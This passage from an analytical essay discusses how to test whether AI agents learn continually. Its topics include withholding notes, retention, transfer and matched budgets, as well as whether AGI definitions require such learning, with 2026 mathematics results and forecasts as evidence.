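Once a system has a gain, researchers can find out how much of it depends on notes by testing the system without them. Let B be its stateless baseline, A its score with notes, and U its score after the same experience with the notes withheld. Then

A − B = (A − U) + (U − B)

If the agent scores 40% at baseline (B), 70% with its notes (A) and 55% without them (U), then 15 points of the gain remain without the notes and 15 disappear. When the notes are removed, the agent should keep its instructions and any reference documents the baseline also had. Otherwise the test would measure how much the agent depends on ordinary information about the job.

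For a system with frozen weights, U equals B apart from chance, so the test is unnecessary. It is useful for systems that change both their notes and their weights. Even then, the two parts of the gain do not reliably show how much the notes and the weights each contributed, because both may hold the same lesson. In that case, removing the notes would not reduce performance, even though the notes alone could have produced the whole gain. Researchers should therefore also test the notes with the original weights.

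Defenders of notes can object that it is unfair to test an agent without its notes if they are always available to it, like Otto's notebook. A historian would write a worse book without her library, but we wouldn't conclude that she had learned nothing in thirty years.

The usual reply is that the historian would still do far better than a first-year student. She knows which documents to look for and which claims sound wrong, and she would find her way around an unfamiliar archive sooner. A frozen agent without its notes has no such advantage over a new copy. This suggests that a fairer test would replace the library instead of removing it. The experienced agent and a new copy would get the same unfamiliar archive. The experienced agent would leave behind its notes on particular facts but keep any general advice it had written about research. If it did better than the new copy, it would have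 learned something about using archives, even though the lesson was in its notes.

The objection also exposes a weakness in the test, which withholds notes but leaves the adapter in place, and so assumes that the adapter is part of the learner. An engineer can remove an adapter as easily as a folder of notes, and the model returns to its baseline in both cases. The adapter is always in use, while a note may not be. That makes the adapter's lesson more reliably available, but it doesn't prove that only the adapter counts as learning.

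So the score without notes shouldn't decide whether an agent has learned. Operators can use it to see what the agent could still do if the notes were lost, a customer had them deleted, or a search missed the right one. Xu and colleagues recommend reporting both scores, which lets readers apply either view of the learner.

### Changed facts, lost lessons and the next job

A system that only accumulates lessons may do well until the world changes. After the database gets its new price column, researchers can count how many questions the agent needs to recover its earlier score. They should also check that it still reads guitar prices correctly, because an agent that discards everything it knew has not corrected a belief. The poker task brings back earlier opponents, so an agent that adapted to the second opponent by forgetting the first will have to relearn how the first one plays.

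To test retention, researchers would teach the agent a lesson, give it several hundred unrelated tasks, and then test whether it still applies the lesson without a reminder. This rules out improvement that lasts only while the relevant material is recent. Systems that keep notes need the test too, because a note can remain on disk without reaching the model. Hu, Long and Wang (2026) found that forgetting reappears in agents with frozen weights because old and new experiences compete for limited space in the context.

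A single test after a change of task can make a temporary drop in performance look like permanent loss. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* describes a "stability gap", in which performance on old tasks drops sharply when a new one begins and later recovers. Testing at several points would show whether performance recovers. Retention scores, like those for backward transfer, need to appear beside scores on new tasks.

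An agent may also have learned one job thoroughly without getting better at learning jobs. Researchers can test this by comparing it with a fresh copy of itself on a new database with different conventions. Suppose the fresh copy starts at 40% and needs 20 questions to reach 70%. If the experienced agent starts at 50% but improves at the same rate, it has carried over useful knowledge. If it also starts at 40% but reaches 70% after eight questions, it has learned how to investigate databases. This second kind of improvement would not show up in forward transfer, which measures only starting performance.

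*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* makes a similar distinction by separately measuring how experience affects an agent's starting point, exploration, and final result under a fixed budget.

### Equal budgets

A system can also score higher because it uses more resources. Xu and colleagues propose matching the systems on number of examples, computation for training and for answering, tokens, response time and storage. The baseline should be allowed the same resources, for instance to run more queries or to attempt each problem several times and choose the best answer. Otherwise, gains from extra computation may be credited to memory.

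Both systems also need the same data. If a weight learner trains on expert solutions, the agent with notes should be able to read them. Practice questions written by a stronger model also count as extra data for whichever system receives them. Researchers should choose a system's settings on different sequences from those in the final test, because tuning over a whole sequence gives the system information about what comes later in it.

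A test can't match every computing resource at every moment, because most of the computation for training happens in advance and much of the computation for notes happens with each question. The fair approach is to report results for several lengths of use, counting all the resources used up to each point.

### Three predicted patterns

The tests should produce different patterns of results for three idealised systems. A lookup system saves solved cases and repeats the answer to the one closest to a new problem. An in-context learner is a frozen model that reasons about its notes and can write general rules. A weight learner trains on its experience and keeps no notes.

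| Test | Lookup system | In-context learner | Weight learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain over baseline | Only on repeated or very similar tasks | Also on related tasks | Also on related tasks, if training works |
| New combinations | No improvement | Improves if it can find and apply the right rules | Improves if training has captured the rules |
| Notes withheld | Returns to baseline | Returns to baseline | No change |
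| Changed facts | Wrong until someone replaces the entry | Can rewrite the note, but may trust the old one | Needs more training, which may affect other lessons |
| Long unrelated work | Keeps the answer if search still finds it | Keeps the lesson if search still finds it | May forget without further practice |
| Learning the next task | No faster | Faster if its notes contain good general advice | Faster if training has improved how it investigates |
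| Equal budgets | Cheap, with little benefit on new tasks | Pays to read notes each time | Pays mainly for training in advance |

All three systems can show a large gain if the tasks are similar enough. Testing on new combinations distinguishes the lookup system from the in-context learner, and withholding the notes distinguishes the in-context learner from the weight learner. Real systems will often show a mix of these patterns. For example, a system with both notes and weight updates might lose half its gain without the notes.

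A model that has only memorised statements in training could pass the withholding test while behaving much like a lookup system. To detect this, researchers need to test new combinations with the notes withheld, both before and after the experience. An improvement would show that the weights hold something the model can use beyond the cases it trained on.

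## Whether general intelligence needs continual learning

Tests like these can show whether a system has learned something that lasts. Whether general intelligence requires such learning depends on what the term means, and people who use it often don't define it. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, NVIDIA's chief executive Jensen Huang said "AGI has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman agreed. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither gave a definition or a test, and that the field has no generally accepted test.

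### What the definitions require

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines a generally intelligent AI as one that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and quality of its thinking. The paper adapts a theory that psychologists built from a century of intelligence testing, and scores ten abilities at up to 10 points each. One of these is long-term memory storage, the ability to take in and keep new information from recent experience. GPT-4 scored 27 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 57, but both scored zero on memory storage.

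Hendrycks and colleagues count only a score of 100 as general intelligence, so a system that can't store new memories can't qualify. It is less clear what would earn the points for storage. Their sample questions include naming someone the system met yesterday and formatting a balance sheet to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An agent with a well-kept file of notes could do both. Hendrycks and colleagues would object, because they regard long contexts and retrieval as "capability contortions", which use a strength to hide a weakness. Their own example of a real memory is an adapter that keeps adjusting the model's weights. But their questions don't test how a system remembers. If an agent answered every storage question from its notes, they would have to either award the points or write a question that can't be answered from notes.

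They also warn that a system could score 90 with no memory storage and still suffer from a kind of amnesia. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that such a system would be generally intelligent at all, and objects to giving every ability the same weight. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) tries averages that don't let strengths make up for weaknesses. One is the geometric mean, which for ten scores is

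(a₁ × a₂ × … × a₁₀)^(1/10)

A system with nine scores of 100 and one of 1 has an ordinary average of about 90 and a geometric mean of about 63. If the last score is zero, the geometric mean is zero. A forgetful system falls short of general intelligence on either measure, but the choice of average changes how close it appears to be.

Shane Legg, who co-founded Google DeepMind with Hassabis, distinguishes minimal AGI from full AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* explains that minimal AGI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do, while full AGI covers the whole human range, including developing new scientific theories. Legg would test a system on the typical tasks, then give teams months to look for a weakness, with access to every detail of the system. The teams would soon notice if the system forgot each day's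 corrections overnight. If it remembered them by reading a file, then to fail it they would have to find a task on which relying on the file made it perform worse than a person.

Hassabis's standard for general intelligence is close to Legg's higher one. In an interview quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, he said that general intelligence should perform consistently across all cognitive tasks, and he listed long-term memory, reasoning and hierarchical planning among the missing abilities.

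| Definition | Does it require lasting learning? | Could notes be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues: matches a well-educated adult in ten abilities | Yes, as one of the ten | Probably on the sample questions, though they consider retrieval no substitute |
| Legg's minimal AGI: does what most people typically do | In practice, because most people learn new jobs | Yes, if testers find no weak point |
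| Hassabis: the full range of human abilities | Yes | Unknown, since the range includes inventing theories |
| Patel: can automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs | If those jobs depend on knowledge specific to a workplace | If a worker could write that knowledge down |

None of these definitions requires the weights to change. Under them, a system could also matter a great deal without being generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues define "Recursive AI", which could carry out all of AI research and development without people, and say that some strategically important systems could arrive before general intelligence does.

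### What carried the proofs of 2026 forward

Mathematics provides the best evidence that a system can do original research without continual learning. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and settled special cases of another 27%.

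OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. Dent (2026) adds in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that, according to OpenAI, most results came from a single prompt to a single agent. An agent working this way can't build up experience over weeks, so on most of these problems the model worked much as a stateless baseline does. Original mathematics of this kind evidently doesn't require continual learning.

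Some of the papers build on one another. One proves that no algorithm can decide, for every equation made from whole numbers, unknowns, addition and multiplication, whether it has a solution in fractions. Its proof relies on two other new results from the same release. All three papers are dated 6 or 7 October, which leaves little time for a training run, so the model probably received the earlier results as text. However, the dates may only record the latest revisions, and OpenAI published its prompts and summaries of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

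A finished proof shows what a model can do but not how it remembered things. In *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, OpenAI announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about how sharply waves can focus, and described its manuscripts as raw research data. We can't tell from the proof whether the model kept notes, read other agents' work or had trained on earlier results.

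Agents at the company Axiom Math translated the classification of finite simple groups into Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. (Finite simple groups are the basic building blocks of finite symmetries.) The original proof is about 15,000 pages long. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that dozens of agents, directed by engineers and mathematicians, produced 43.1 million lines of code in 24 days. According to Huxiu, the system split the work into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks. The project's website, *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, shows the agents' starting plan, the repository of Lean code and a panel for messages. These files could carry progress from one agent to the next without any change to the weights, whether or not Axiom also trained its models during the project.

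Theorems checked in Lean are also unusually good notes, because an agent can use them without rereading the proofs or wondering whether a colleague made a mistake. Repeated rewriting damaged the lessons that GPT-5.4 drew from puzzles, but Lean rejects a rewritten proof that contains an error. Axiom has since extended the idea in *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, which presents a library of some 16 million lines based on a 7,500-page reference work on geometry. People and agents can import theorems from the library into new proofs.

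An earlier project on parts of the same classification shows how an agent can keep working for days. Han (2026), in *China Science Daily*, describes FormaTheoria, a system built by a team led from Tsinghua University. It keeps a "proof map" that splits large goals into smaller theorems, passes successful results upwards and records failed approaches so that agents don't repeat them. In about seven months it produced 994,000 lines of code. Its longest run lasted 9.17 days, during which it compressed its information hundreds of times.

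Patel complained that a single compression could lose the reason for a decision. FormaTheoria could continue through hundreds of compressions because its map and code held the important results. Hendrycks and colleagues had argued that long contexts would fail on tasks with days or weeks of accumulated material. That may still be true of contexts alone, but contexts combined with carefully organised files were enough for this task.

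### Jobs that nobody has written down

Almost everything needed to solve a mathematical problem is available from the start. The definitions are public, most of the earlier literature can go into training, and a program can check the answer. A podcast editor has to find out what a particular audience likes, and no program can check whether a clip is good. Even in mathematics, people did some of the work that depends on judgement. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that AI systems helped to produce a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, but that human researchers still set the agenda, supplied the initial strategies and had to make sense of the results.

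AI systems perform worse when they have to discover how their surroundings work. The best system on Continual Learning Bench had a normalised gain of about 25%, although the models tested were older than GPT-6 Astra. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. This gap is consistent with Patel's view but does not confirm it, because a model could fail at computer tasks by misreading the screen or planning badly rather than by failing to learn from experience.

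The clearest sign that carrying information forward matters is Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests, but only 62.7% with the standard software. Letting the same model keep its reasoning produced this large improvement without any training, though the two set-ups may differ in other ways, and this kind of memory need last only as long as one environment.

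### Retraining as slow learning

Leech and colleagues recall that five years earlier, every AI system struggled with simple school word problems. Systems have since progressed to open questions in mathematics, mostly because companies replaced one frozen model with a better one. If we treat a company and its successive models as a single learner, that learner has been learning continually, with the company's staff deciding what it studies.

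For some lessons, periodic retraining works nearly as well as learning on the job. Suppose a company starts training a new model every six months, using data collected up to that point, and takes two months to train and release it. On average, a new lesson reaches users after five months, three before the next training run starts and two before the release. If the lesson stays useful for three years, users miss about 14% of that time. But if it stays useful for only a month, it is obsolete before any model that has learned it is released.

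Shorter intervals would help with the second kind of lesson. In a comment on Patel's essay, a writer of *AI 2027* says that continual learning arrives gradually in that scenario, as a company adds fine-tuning every week and later every day, using more and more data from real work. Retraining also need not mean starting again. Transformer wrote that developers have to retrain a model on all its old data along with the new, but a reader replied that they can continue training an existing model while replaying some of the old data.

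Even a daily schedule doesn't help with lessons that suit only one customer, such as the rule about prices in cents. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that the first commercial weight updates will be ones that a provider can calculate in advance and share among many users, because separate weights for each user are expensive to run. It also raises the possibility that companies will pay for their own versions of a model, which would keep training on their code, documents and internal messages. That would bring retraining much closer to what Patel wants from an employee.

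Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, would still distinguish retraining from learning on the job. Liu told Transformer that to learn as people do, a system would have to collect its own training data from new experiences, work out what problem it is trying to solve, and absorb the answer without overwriting old memories. When a company retrains a model, its staff do much of this. So retraining can replace on-the-job learning where lessons are widely shared and change slowly, but it is poorly suited to learning one firm's habits, as a new employee does in the first month.

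### How Patel's forecasts have fared

Most of Patel's dated forecasts concern 2028 or later. The earlier ones, and a few by people he disagreed with, can already be compared with events:

| Forecast | Due | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Douglas and Bricken: an agent will do your taxes when you tell it to | End of 2026 | Looks unlikely, as Patel said |
| Douglas: a satisfying solution to continual learning | 2026 | Looks wrong on the published evidence |
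| Patel: a flawed early version of continual learning will come before one that works as people do | No date | Consistent with events so far |
| Patel: labs will release something they call continual learning, and it will be real progress | Probably 2026 | Partly right |
| Patel: under 25% of white-collar employment would go if progress stopped in mid-2025 | Conditional | Untestable, because progress didn't stop |
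| Patel: an even chance that AI can do a small business's taxes | 2028 | Open |
| Patel: an even chance that AI learns any white-collar job as a person would | 2032 | Open |

Patel bet against the tax agent because an attempt might take two hours before anyone could score it, developers had little recorded computer use to train on, and even simple-looking training ideas had taken years to get right. Astra's score on OSWorld 2.0 supports his caution, although the benchmark doesn't test doing taxes. Most people wouldn't trust a tax return to an agent that fails more than a quarter of its computer tasks.

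Whether the forecast about a release in 2026 holds depends on whether one accepts notes as learning. Memory features that save and reorganise notes have reached customers. Google's sleep framework is progress on weight updates, but it is a research result, not a product that learns a customer's business. Douglas's prediction looks too optimistic, since the sleep framework's published experiments still involve short sequences of lessons.

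The achievements in mathematics weaken one of Patel's premises, although he made no forecast about them. He wrote that people are useful mainly because they build up context and improve with practice, rather than because of their raw intelligence. In mathematics, where the context is already in print, raw problem-solving has proved very useful.

He also expected the yearly chance of reaching general intelligence to fall sharply after 2030. Companies had been increasing the computation used in training more than fourfold a year, and he thought limits on chips, power and money would end that growth. If learning on the job needs a new algorithm and researchers haven't found it by then, they would have to keep looking without such rapid growth in computation.

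### Needed, enough, useful or free

Someone who calls continual learning the missing step could mean that general intelligence is impossible without it, that nothing else is missing, that it would help a lot, or that researchers have to solve it separately. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

The claim that nothing else is missing is the easiest to reject, at least for the models Patel was writing about. GPT-5 scored 57 out of 100 on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues, and memory storage accounts for only 10 of the 43 missing points. The rest are for speed (7), visual processing, working memory and accurate recall (6 each), hearing (4), reasoning (3) and general knowledge (1). Perfect memory storage by itself would have raised the score to 67. Learning might then have improved some of the other abilities through practice, but a system that needs thousands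 of examples for each small improvement could learn continually and still be useless as a new employee.

Neither side seriously disputes that carrying experience forward helps, but they disagree about how much a job depends on it. Without its map, FormaTheoria would have wasted days on repeated failures, while a three-hour proof needed nothing similar.

Whether general intelligence requires continual learning depends on the definition of general intelligence and on the kind of continual learning. Under most of the definitions above, a system has to retain what it learns in some way. The stronger claim is that its weights have to change while it works. To support that claim, researchers would need to find ordinary jobs at which a leading model with frozen weights and good notes stops improving, while a copy whose weights are updated on the job keeps improving. The results in mathematics can't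 provide this evidence, because so little of that work depended on unwritten experience.

Continual learning could also be necessary without being a separate step, if it arrives as a by-product of other progress. Lambert expects further scaling to produce it. The *AI 2027* commenter expects automated research to produce it, and thinks flexible learning that seems likely to arrive in 2032 could come within months once AI does most of the work on algorithms. Greenblatt, commenting on the same essay, expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best people at learning quickly on the job.

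Researchers could test Lambert's version now by giving several generations of frozen models the same note-keeping software and the same series of unfamiliar tasks. If newer models gain much more from the same experience, and don't just start from a higher baseline, part of the ability is arriving without a new way of learning.
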